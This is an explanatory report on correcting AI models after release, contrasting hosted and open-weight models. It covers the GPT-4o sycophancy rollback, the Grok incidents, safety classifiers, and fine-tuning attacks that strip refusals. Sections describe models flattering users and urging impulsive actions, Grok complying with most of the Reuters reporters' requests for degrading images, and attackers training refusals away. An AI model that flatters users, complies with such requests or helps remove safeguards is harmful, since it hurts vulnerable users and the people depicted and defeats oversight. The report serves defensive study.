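# Retrofitting safeguards onto AI models that are already released

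## What can a developer still change once a model has been released?

Retrofitting a safeguard means adding a protection to an AI model after people have started using it. A safeguard is any measure, inside the model or around it, meant to stop the model causing harm. Examples include training that makes a chatbot decline to help with a bomb, a filter that screens its answers, and a hidden mark in the pictures a model makes. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) argues that developers' tests before launch are unlikely to catch everything. Some misuse appears only after release, and users find ways to make a released model more capable. What a developer can do about a problem found after release depends mostly on who has a copy of the model.

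### Weights, training and release

A model like the one behind ChatGPT is a neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how training sets the weights. A program feeds the network examples of text, images or sound and adjusts the weights a little whenever the output is wrong. The first and longest round, pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more. Fine-tuning, which comes afterwards and is far cheaper, trains the model further on a smaller set of examples. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is one kind of fine-tuning. The final weights are stored in a set of files, and anyone with those files and enough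 computing power can run the model.

Developers release models in two main ways. With a hosted model, the developer or its cloud partners keep the weights, and users send requests over the internet through an app or an API (which lets other programs use the model). With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and change the weights. People often call these models "open source", although most of their developers don't release the training data or training code.

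Some forms of release fall between openly downloadable weights and access only through the developer's servers. In a gated download, the developer gives the weights only to applicants it approves. In hosted fine-tuning, customers train a model further on their own examples while the weights remain on the developer's servers.

Open release has large benefits. Researchers can study the model's internals, small teams can adapt it to a minority language, and a hospital can run it without sending patient data to anyone. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) adds that a local copy stays unchanged for as long as its owner likes, whereas a company can change a hosted model without notice. This permanence helps laboratories repeat experiments, but it is also the main obstacle for a developer that wants to correct a mistake.

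### Six places where a safeguard can sit

**Training data.** A developer can leave dangerous material out of a model's training data, but not after release, because the finished model has already learned from that data. This applies to both hosted and open-weight models. The developer can still filter the data and train a successor, though building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can fine-tune their copy on the material the developer left out.

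Refusal training changes a model's weights, and so does unlearning, which is training meant to remove specific knowledge. If a model is hosted, only the developer can change its weights, except that customers with hosted fine-tuning can change versions that the developer can still switch off. If a model is open-weight, anyone who has downloaded it can change their own copy but nobody else's. The developer can publish a corrected version, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that such a fix works only where others choose to adopt it. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. Many of those others will have built derivatives by changing or merging the released weights, and a derivative inherits the original's flaws.

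A developer can change the code that generates a hosted language model's output at any time, because that code runs on the developer's servers. The model's weights yield only a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. A separate program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The program can add some kinds of watermark, a hidden statistical signal that a detector can find, as it picks words. Users who download a model run this program on their own machines, so they can switch the watermark off.

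**The serving system.** Between the user and a hosted model stands a good deal of ordinary software: the system prompt (standing instructions placed before every conversation), safety classifiers that flag or block harmful requests and answers, account checks, usage limits and logs. O'Brien and colleagues list five corrections that a developer can make with such controls:

- restrict or block particular users
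- limit how often people can use the model
- restrict what it can do, for instance by filtering its output
- prohibit certain applications
- shut it down

The scheme excludes downloadable models because its restrictions are "largely unenforceable" on them. A developer can publish a classifier with the weights, but users can choose not to run it.

Large models are a partial exception because they need expensive hardware. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the chips for running Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, cost $200,000 or more. Many users therefore turn to a company that runs the model for them. That company can filter requests and close accounts, much as the developer of a hosted model can, but customers it turns away may find another provider or rent the hardware to run the model themselves.

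**The distribution channel.** A developer can close the app and API through which people use a hosted model. People usually download an open-weight model's weights from a hosting platform such as Hugging Face, which can take the files down. Bengio and colleagues regard removal as a significant barrier for casual wrongdoers, but not for motivated ones, who can look for a copy stored or posted elsewhere.

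Some defences work outside the model. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and employers can require a second proof of identity at login. These measures work the same way whether an attacker used a hosted model or a downloaded one, and others can introduce them without the developer's help. They matter more for open-weight models because they are the only defences added after release that can still limit what attackers do with copies they already have. However, Bengio and colleagues found little research on how well most of these measures work against harms that involve AI.

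### Why a model is harder to correct than a program

A *patch* is a change to a released model, or to the system around it, meant to correct a particular flaw. A *rollback* replaces the deployed version with an earlier one. *Deprecation* is the planned and announced end of service for a hosted model. *Withdrawal* stops further supply of a model, while *recall* gets back or disables the copies users already have. Product-safety law distinguishes withdrawal from recall in much the same way. Withdrawing a hosted model has the same effect as a recall, because users never had a copy. The developer of an open-weight model can withdraw it but, for practical purposes, cannot recall it.

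A developer can correct a released model by training it further or editing its weights directly, but then has to find out what else has changed. The model's behaviour comes from a vast number of weights acting together, none of them written by hand, and weights that contribute to a harmful answer contribute to harmless ones too. The software term "patch" is therefore misleading, because a programmer who finds a bug can usually identify the faulty lines, rewrite them and check that the rest of the program runs as before.

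A change meant to fix one thing in a model often affects others. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, review attempts to change single beliefs inside a model, for example by teaching it a false version of a dangerous procedure. Such changes do not generalise reliably, and they can interfere with other corrections and affect related beliefs. Conversely, Tse and colleagues cite experiments in which further training on harmless, commonly used data weakened a model's safety training.

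Users also may not replace a flawed model as readily as they would install a security update. Skipping a security update mostly leaves a person's own computer exposed, which gives them a reason to install it. But someone may keep the old version of a model because they want to use its flaw, and other people bear the harm. Even a perfect patch for an open-weight model would therefore be least likely to reach the people who would misuse the model.

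A developer can make some corrections without retraining the model, such as rewriting the system prompt or adding a classifier. This part of the work resembles software maintenance, but only whoever runs the servers that host the model can do it.

### The same flaw in two models

In an invented example, outside researchers find a week after launch that a model writes working exploit code for a common office program whenever the request looks like a homework exercise. The table traces this flaw through all six places, first for a hosted model and then for one that people have downloaded.

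| Place | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer can filter attack code out of the data for its next model. The current one has already learned from it. | The developer can do the same for its next model. Owners of copies can train theirs on more attack code. |
| Weights | The developer rolls back to the previous version, or trains the model to refuse the disguised request and swaps the new version in for everyone. | The developer posts corrected weights. Old copies work as before, and anyone can train the new refusal away. |
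| Generation code | The developer can start to watermark output, which may help to trace it. | Each user controls this program and can delete the watermarking step. |
| Serving system | The developer adds a classifier for such requests, searches its logs for people who exploited the flaw and closes their accounts. | The developer can publish the classifier. Companies that run the model for customers may install it; the owner of a private copy need not. The developer has no logs. |
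| Distribution channel | The developer can suspend the app and the API until it has a fix. | The hosting platform can remove the files, which stops new downloads from that site. |
| Outside world | The maker of the office program closes the hole, and its customers install the update. | The same defence works equally well. |

The developer of the hosted model can also block the requests first, take more time to retrain the model, and suspend it only if necessary. But control over the weights lets the developer limit only future harm. Any break-in code that the model wrote in the first week remains in circulation even after a rollback.

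Casper and colleagues give two examples from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, then returned to an earlier version after outside evaluation found the new one excessively flattering and apt to encourage self-harm. OpenAI has also released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, and could not have reversed that release. Casper and colleagues do not claim that gpt-oss-120b has a similar fault, but if one had been found, OpenAI could have published better weights and asked people to switch.

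A developer that has kept a model on its own servers can publish the weights later, but it cannot withdraw them afterwards. Tse and colleagues treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of the field, and Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 in 2026 shows one way to act on it. The company gave the model first to vetted security partners, then offered wider access and an API, and published the full weights last. The delay postponed the benefits of openness, but until the final step Z.AI could still have changed the model or stopped its release.

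A hosted model keeps its advantage only while its weights stay secret. Stolen weights would be like published ones, except that the developer wouldn't have even the modest help of a cooperative hosting platform. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they doubted that current security would hold against the most capable attackers.

### How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

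Downloadable models are now a few months behind the best hosted ones, so the asymmetry matters more than it would if they were too weak to do much damage. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days since a publicly available hosted model first reached the leading open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leader was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and it was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows daily until a better open-weight model comes out, and Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November. Raschka cautions that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

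Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own general index. For cybersecurity, where misuse is a more immediate worry, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, about half a year behind. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), but they warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

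The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis, found a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. The three-month figure may therefore understate how far open-weight models are behind.

Even the longer estimates leave little time. If the pattern holds, a dangerous skill that first appears in a leading hosted model in December will be within reach of a downloadable model the following year, perhaps as early as March. The developers of the downloadable model can use that time to test it for the skill before they publish its weights.

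## How are hosted models corrected after launch, and do the corrections hold?

The developer of a hosted model can correct it in five main ways, listed roughly from fastest to slowest: rewrite the system prompt, add or retrain a safety classifier, limit a feature or a group of users, roll back to an earlier version, or retrain the model. Switching off a feature, however, can be as quick as editing a prompt. The faster measures tend to suppress a fault without removing its cause, so a developer may apply one first and a slower one afterwards.

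How well these corrections work depends partly on preparation. O'Brien and colleagues place them inside a four-stage process adapted from cybersecurity. First, the developer identifies how the model could cause serious harm, and decides which warning signs will trigger a restriction and who can order it. It also reserves the right to restrict the model in its contracts, so that customers expect it. Second, it monitors how people use the model. Third, when a warning sign appears, it applies the correction, informs customers and helps those with safety-critical uses switch to a fallback. Fourth, it repairs the model, restores the service and looks for the root cause. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that some restrictions should start automatically, because an automated system can fail faster than people can respond.

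### Editing the system prompt

A system prompt is ordinary text, so an edit to it can quickly reach every user. The edit can change a chatbot's tone, its choice of sources or how it handles a kind of request. The model keeps all its abilities because its weights don't change, and the edit's wider effects are hard to predict. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, explains in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts. They are still predicting the next word, and an instruction about one topic can shift their predictions on another.

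Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, also replies publicly to posts on Musk's social network, X. On Friday 4 July 2025, Musk announced that Grok had improved. Over the weekend, NPR reports, xAI added an instruction for Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. By Tuesday, Grok was posting stereotypes about Jews and praise for Hitler, and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the instruction that day. Grok stopped replying in text during the afternoon and later stopped posting images too.

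xAI gave its own explanation late on the following Friday, in a statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. According to xAI, a code change at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought obsolete instructions back into use, and they stayed live for 16 hours. To find the culprits, its engineers ran experiments in which they took instructions out and watched what changed. They settled on three: to be blunt without fear of offending the politically correct, to match the tone and context of a post, and to reply in an engaging way, as a human would. Grok often replies within a public thread, so the instruction to match the tone led it to continue whatever hatred earlier posts contained. xAI deleted the old code, restructured the system around it and published the new prompt.

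NPR and xAI blame different lines in Grok's instructions. Both lines may have contributed, but only xAI could run the experiments needed to find out. The disagreement became important with the next model, Grok 4. The Decoder noted that xAI had removed the "politically incorrect" permission from Grok 3's instructions after the antisemitic posts, yet Grok 4's prompt contained a similar permission. That line may have been harmless if xAI had identified the true cause, but if NPR's account is closer to the truth, xAI restored part of the problem soon after removing it.

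Grok 4 also tended to look up Musk's opinions before answering on contentious subjects, although nothing in its prompt instructed it to. xAI edited the prompt again, and the new instruction was to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok, according to MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated*. This edit could only counteract the behavior, since there was no explicit instruction behind it to remove.

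Prompt edits had caused two earlier incidents that year. Fortune (2025) reported that in February, users reading Grok's prompt found an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer said that a recently hired employee had added it and that the company reversed it as soon as people pointed it out. In May, xAI blamed an unauthorised edit for Grok's repeated false claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. Prompts are easy to edit, which makes them useful for emergency fixes but also lets one employee change the behaviour of the whole service, apparently with little review. If the company publishes the prompt, outsiders may notice such changes.

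### Adding or retraining a classifier

Adding a safety classifier does not change the model. It works better for faults that a reader could recognise from the text alone, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, than for faults of degree, such as flattery. A classifier usually scores each exchange, and the developer chooses the score at which to block. Lowering this threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate questions.

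How long the work takes depends on how many examples the classifier needs. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested a method meant to need very few. It assumes that some jailbreaks, inputs designed to get round a model's safeguards, will always succeed, so a developer should plan to block each one soon after it appears. The developer must first catch a few examples of the new attack. A language model then writes many variations on them, a step called proliferation. The developer fine-tunes a guard classifier on the enlarged set and leaves the model it protects unchanged.

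The researchers built a benchmark to compare several such methods. It measured how often attacks succeeded, both when they resembled the examples given to the defence and when they differed from them. Fine-tuning the guard substantially reduced both rates but modestly increased refusals of harmless requests. Proliferation was important for stopping attacks that differed from the examples, because a classifier trained on a handful of near-identical attacks may learn little beyond their wording. The benchmark supplies the initial examples, but a real developer has to notice the attack first, and *Rapid Response* lists real-time detection among the problems that need more research.

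Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has instead trained strong classifiers in advance. Its Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in 2025, were trained on examples that a language model wrote to fit a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. The developer can revise the rules and generate new examples when a new danger appears. The successor system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses "exchange classifiers", which evaluate the request and the answer together. A first check that needs little compute passes only suspicious exchanges to a second check that needs more.

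Much of the later paper is about reducing computation, because a classifier that reads every exchange adds work to each one. One option is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model already computes as it writes, so it needs very little extra computation. The researchers tested probes on exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Combining probes with a small external classifier stopped more attacks than that classifier alone and used a hundredth of the computation. The combination works well because a probe and an external classifier make more independent mistakes than two external classifiers do, so when one misses an attack, the other has a fair chance of catching it.

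The researchers set every system in this comparison to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. Even that low rate would mean a million refusals a week on a service that handles a billion exchanges in that time. The refusals would probably fall more heavily on people such as toxicologists and vaccine researchers, who ask many more questions that resemble an attack than the average user does. The test also counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point while the model was answering, even if the model had already written part of the answer.

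### Limiting a feature or a group of users

O'Brien and colleagues list more specific corrections of this kind. Besides blocking users or capping their requests, a developer can reduce how much text the model can consider at once, stop customers from fine-tuning it, cut its connection to other programs, or restrict the service to approved customers. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a company raises its hourly limit, and users discover that the model can now run useful automated agents. Some use such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services, and lifts it several months later, after identifying the culprits and adding other controls.

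Developers can impose such limits quickly, without understanding why the model misbehaves. But they have to cover every route to the dangerous function, and xAI's January 2026 restrictions on Grok's image editing did not.

*Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's report on an investigation under the country's private-sector privacy law, describes how Grok came to be used to make sexualised images of real people. People could use Grok through a chatbot built into X, the public @Grok account that replies to posts, or a separate app and website. In July 2025 xAI introduced an image model that was better at preserving a real person's face. On 23 and 24 December it added a button to X that let users edit pictures there, including other people's. Users began making sexualised images of real women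 and children, and xAI started to investigate on 28 December. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. The commissioner took no position on the exact numbers.

xAI corrected the tool in steps. It first restricted it to paying subscribers, then changed course under pressure from European regulators. On 14 January, about three weeks after the button appeared, the company said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. According to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026), this applied to all users on X, subscribers included.

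Sexualised Grok images did become less common in public. AI Forensics, a European non-profit group, found people in minimal clothing in over half of the Grok images it sampled between 25 December and 1 January, but in close to 10% by 13 and 14 January. Much of that fall came before or just as the company announced its new block, so the earlier limit to subscribers or some unannounced change may have caused it. But Euronews (2026) reported that AI Forensics could still get sexualised images from Grok after the announcement, and that nudity or sexual activity made up most of the user-generated content in a mid-January analysis. That majority is so far from the 10% figure that the two samples probably came from different parts of the service.

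Nine Reuters reporters ran a more direct test, which appeared in the Irish Examiner as *Grok still produces sexualized images*. They gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, saying that the subject had not consented. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%). In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had told it that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 that the image would be used to degrade them. In a second round on 27 and 28 January, it produced images for 29 of 43 requests (67%). With so few requests, the drop could be chance, and xAI did not answer when Reuters asked what had changed between the rounds. The reporters did not test requests for full nudity or explicit sex acts.

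The reporters also sent the same or nearly the same requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every one. It was therefore technically possible at the time to refuse these requests. xAI had blocked the most visible route, the public account, but left the chatbot largely unchanged.

In June the Canadian privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, acknowledged that xAI and X had added several layers of safeguards, but concluded that the companies had not shown that these worked. xAI could not estimate how many harmful images its separate app had made because it had no reliable way to count them. In The Canadian Press' *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026), Dufresne says he recommended suspending the tool until proper safeguards were in place. The companies declined, and he had no power to force them. The next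 day International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still available on Grok. This is weaker evidence about the fix than the Reuters test, since users may have made those images before the fix.

Other authorities were also dissatisfied. When the European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January, an official said that X's measures had not convinced it, according to a report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, asked the High Court in July to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok. The European case was still undecided in early December, when *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle,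 2026) argued that the trouble began long before the December launch. X had published three annual reports on the risks of its service without assessing Grok in any of them, and xAI's safety team reportedly had two or three members for most of 2025. A team that small would have struggled to carry out the first two stages of O'Brien and colleagues' process.

### Rolling back

A rollback can undo any fault an update introduced, even one nobody yet understands, but it can't fix a fault the earlier version shares. It also removes whatever the update improved.

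OpenAI's reversal of an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is the best-documented example. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, said the update had made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous" because the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, explained the training in more detail and described the fault as more serious than flattery, since the model had been validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions.

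OpenAI produces such an update by fine-tuning a pre-trained model on examples of ideal answers and then applying reinforcement learning. The model answers a set of prompts, and the training process scores the answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

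An extra training signal can do harm, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' approval gives them 4 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.6. If each signal counts for half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.5 to 6, and training pushes the model towards flattery. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that something like this had happened, and that changes which had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data.

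OpenAI's tests before launch missed the fault partly because none of the required ones measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk and was researching related problems. Its automated evaluations, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding and general usefulness, gave good results. Its safety evaluations mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. Users also liked the update in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of others. This was weak reassurance, because user approval had also been used in training. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable figures and launched the update.

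The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched early use over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began the full rollback. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. Some users therefore had the flawed version for up to five days, the last two with the edited prompt.

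After the rollback, OpenAI promised to let behavioural problems, such as deception or an unreliable personality, block a launch even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, planned an optional early-testing phase for some updates, and promised to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. These promises address the failure more directly than the rollback, which only returned users to a version that had gone through the same incomplete tests.

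### Retraining the model

Retraining is the slowest of the five corrections and the only one that tries to change what the model has learned. OpenAI needed it after the rollback because restoring the old GPT-4o did not make the next update less flattering. The company had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Each required further training on top of the base model and a new evaluation.

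Even successful retraining may leave the dangerous ability in place. O'Brien and colleagues write that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to favour the ones they prefer, steers it away from harmful outputs without directly removing the capability. Developers also use adversarial training, in which they attack their own model and train it to refuse. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, found that such methods had improved and that attacks on safeguards were succeeding less often. Still, an attacker with ten tries got through about half the time, according to developers' own figures for models released up to July 2025.

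Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models then gave malicious advice on entirely different subjects. No developer would choose that training as a safety fix, but the experiments show that a narrow change can have strange side effects far outside its target area.

### Can a hosted model always be patched?

The developer of a hosted model can replace it on the server, so users don't have to install anything. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o this way in about a day, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The developer can also compare refusals, complaints and successful attacks before and after a fix.

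A patch usually addresses a failure that somebody has already found. xAI's first block covered the public account where the scandal had occurred, but users could still get the same images through the chatbot. A classifier trained by rapid response can catch variants of a known attack, but a new attack may succeed before the developer has an example to train on. Corrections can also introduce new faults. GPT-4o became sycophantic after an update meant to improve it, and by xAI's account, Grok's antisemitic posts followed a routine code change that revived old instructions. These cases became public because they went badly, so they can't be used to estimate how often corrections fail. They do show that an update can make a hosted model worse for everyone overnight, because a faulty change reaches users as quickly as a fix does.

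Developers can measure whether a fix works only if they have a way to measure the problem. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy until after the rollback, and xAI still had no count of harmful images from its app months after the restrictions. Outsiders sometimes supply the missing test. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, said in a 14 October update to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) that it had found some accounts without a verified age could still reach pornography on X. The company corrected this as soon as Ofcom raised it. The fault was in X's age checks, not in Grok, and Ofcom's inquiry into illegal content on X, which began with the Grok images, remained open.

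A developer that can restrict its model may also choose not to. xAI could have suspended image editing at any time, as the Canadian commissioner wanted, but decided against it. O'Brien and colleagues expected such reluctance, since a company that restricts its model can lose customers, reputation and ground to less careful competitors. They cite two early models that developers did withdraw quickly. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days in 2022, when hardly anyone had built on either.

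In another of their scenarios, attackers find ways around a model's filters faster than the company can close them, and it has to withdraw the model. A developer still has that option when every patch has failed, but the longer the model has been in service, the more customers' products will stop working when it is withdrawn.

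## Can refusals be added to a model that people have already downloaded?

The developer of an open-weight model can't change the copies that people have already downloaded. It can only offer a corrected version that refuses more requests or a safety classifier to run beside the old one, and both depend on the cooperation of whoever runs the model.

### What refusal training changes

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) points out that pre-trained models already contain harmful knowledge in many fields. Refusal training affects only whether the model uses that knowledge in an answer. Trainers show the model harmful requests paired with the refusals they want. They may also give it two answers to the same request and adjust the weights to make the refusal more likely than the other answer.

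Suppose a model is asked 100 times how to make a poison, and it begins with the first ingredient 90 times and with "I can't help with that" once. Refusal training might reverse those figures. The model generates each word based on the words before it, so an answer that opens with a refusal usually continues as one. But the training leaves the recipe in the weights and only makes the model unlikely to start giving it.

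Refusal training makes a model more likely to refuse but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so anyone who has downloaded the model can make refusals less likely again with further training. Researchers measure this training in steps, each a small adjustment to the weights after the model processes a batch of examples. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) notes that a handful of steps can break ordinary refusal training.

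### Publishing a corrected version

When a developer finds requests that its model should have refused, it can fine-tune the model to refuse them, test the result and upload new weights. If it also takes down the old files, people who download the model from its page afterwards get the fix by default. A company that runs the model for a million customers can give all of them the new refusals by installing the new version. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* adds that a safer replacement can make a withdrawn model obsolete sooner.

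There appear to be no published figures on how quickly corrected versions of a model replace flawed ones, and the nearest evidence is indirect. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024) compared snapshots of the site's 1,000 most popular models and found that about half the list changed from one snapshot to the next. Turnover was much lower on NPM, a registry of ordinary software packages. Users of open-weight models evidently switch models quickly. However, a model that drops off the list may still be running in many products, and its replacement may come from another developer and have weaker refusals.

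*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) found the same vulnerable models persisting in program code, software packages, derivatives and finished applications. Existing records only partly link these uses, so a developer that issues a warning may be unable to tell who still depends on the old model. Flaws also spread between packages in ordinary software, but a program usually declares which packages it uses, while a fine-tuned model may carry no record of the model it was built from.

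A business that hears about the fix and has built a derivative model must still repeat its own fine-tuning on the corrected weights and test the product again. The developer can make this more worthwhile by putting the fix into a model that is also better in other ways. That might persuade many honest users to switch, but not people who keep the old version because it answers harmful requests.

### Publishing a classifier to run beside the model

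A classifier doesn't alter the model, so operators can also use it with old copies and derivatives. One example is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI fine-tuned from its gpt-oss models and published in October 2025, also with open weights.

A traditional safety classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples, without being given the rules behind the labels. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes a written policy along with the text to be judged, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that an operator can change the rules by rewriting the policy, without retraining anything. This is useful after release, when people discover kinds of misuse that nobody had planned for. In March 2026 OpenAI published ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, described in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). Operators who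 already ran the classifier could add these policies as text.

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. Reasoning about every message also takes time and computing power. In some of OpenAI's recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computation. Like Anthropic, OpenAI limits this by first running a check that uses less computing power, but a small business running a free model may not want to pay even for that.

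In an outside comparison, *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) tested the smaller version of the classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, against several jailbreaks. The classifier performed better than Llama Guard, another openly available classifier, but worse than a model the researchers had trained for safety themselves. The researchers also used Llama Guard to score the results, so the exact ranking may partly depend on how Llama Guard classifies responses.

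A classifier's accuracy matters only if someone switches it on, and OpenAI leaves operators to decide "how, if at all" to use its results. The UK AI Security Institute still considers classifiers useful against accidental harm and unsophisticated misusers, and as a component that honest businesses can build into their products. If a teenager asks a homework app for a bomb recipe, for instance, any filter the app's maker installed will apply, whereas someone who runs the same model on their own computer has no filter unless they set one up.

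The security firms SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days scanning the internet for computers running Ollama, a program for using downloaded models. They found 175,000, operating without the guardrails and monitoring that hosted providers typically supply, according to SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse*. A news report carried by LexisNexis adds that the researchers identified hundreds of cases in which someone had explicitly removed guardrails. If the full number is close to that, most owners had never added safeguards, rather than rejecting them. In that case, the makers of programs like Ollama might protect more people by switching on a classifier by default than a model's developer can by publishing one separately.

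### How later training weakens refusals

Refusals in a corrected version last only until someone trains them away. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how well 21 open-weight models withstood nine kinds of tampering, meaning changes to a model's weights or its internal calculations. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0, for a refusal or useless reply, to 1, for specific and convincing help. They counted a result only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning, because a model that agrees to everything but reasons badly isn't much use to a criminal.

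All 21 models scored above 0.74 under the attack that was most effective on each. These models were small, with up to about 8 billion weights, and the best open-weight models are far larger. But preliminary tests on models with 32 and 70 billion weights gave similar results, so size alone doesn't seem to protect the refusals.

Harmless fine-tuning also weakened refusals. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model trained to refuse, the average score was 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning. A bank that fine-tunes a corrected model on its own documents could therefore undo part of the correction without noticing. It would need to repeat the refusal tests afterward, even if the developer had tested the version it downloaded.

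### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant training rehearses attacks in advance. The method of Tamirisa and colleagues, called TAR (for Tampering Attack Resistance), works as follows:

1. The developer gives the model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training.
2. The training program simulates an attacker by briefly fine-tuning a temporary copy on harmful material.
3. It measures how much of the safeguard the copy has lost. A larger loss means a larger penalty.
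4. It adjusts the original model's weights to reduce that penalty, while a second penalty discourages damage to the model's harmless abilities.
5. It repeats the process many times with different simulated attacks.

In simplified form, the program tries to minimise

*a* × (safeguard lost after a simulated attack) + *b* × (ordinary ability lost),

where the first quantity is an average over the attacks. The developer chooses *a* and *b*. Raising *a* puts more weight on resisting attackers, but the model may become worse at everything else.

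How the program measures a lost safeguard also matters. To keep attackers from recovering dangerous knowledge, the researchers rewarded the attacked copy for being as unsure as possible about the next word. This worked better than rewarding the model for making the attacker's training error as large as possible. With that reward, the error rose sharply early in the attack and then fell again, so the attacker only had to keep training.

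TAR's main results concern knowledge that the developer had first tried to remove by unlearning. On multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, where guessing would score 25%, the unprotected model scored 70.5%. The TAR model scored 28.1% before tampering and 35.2% on average after 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. Every other defence in the comparison scored above 60% after the attacks.

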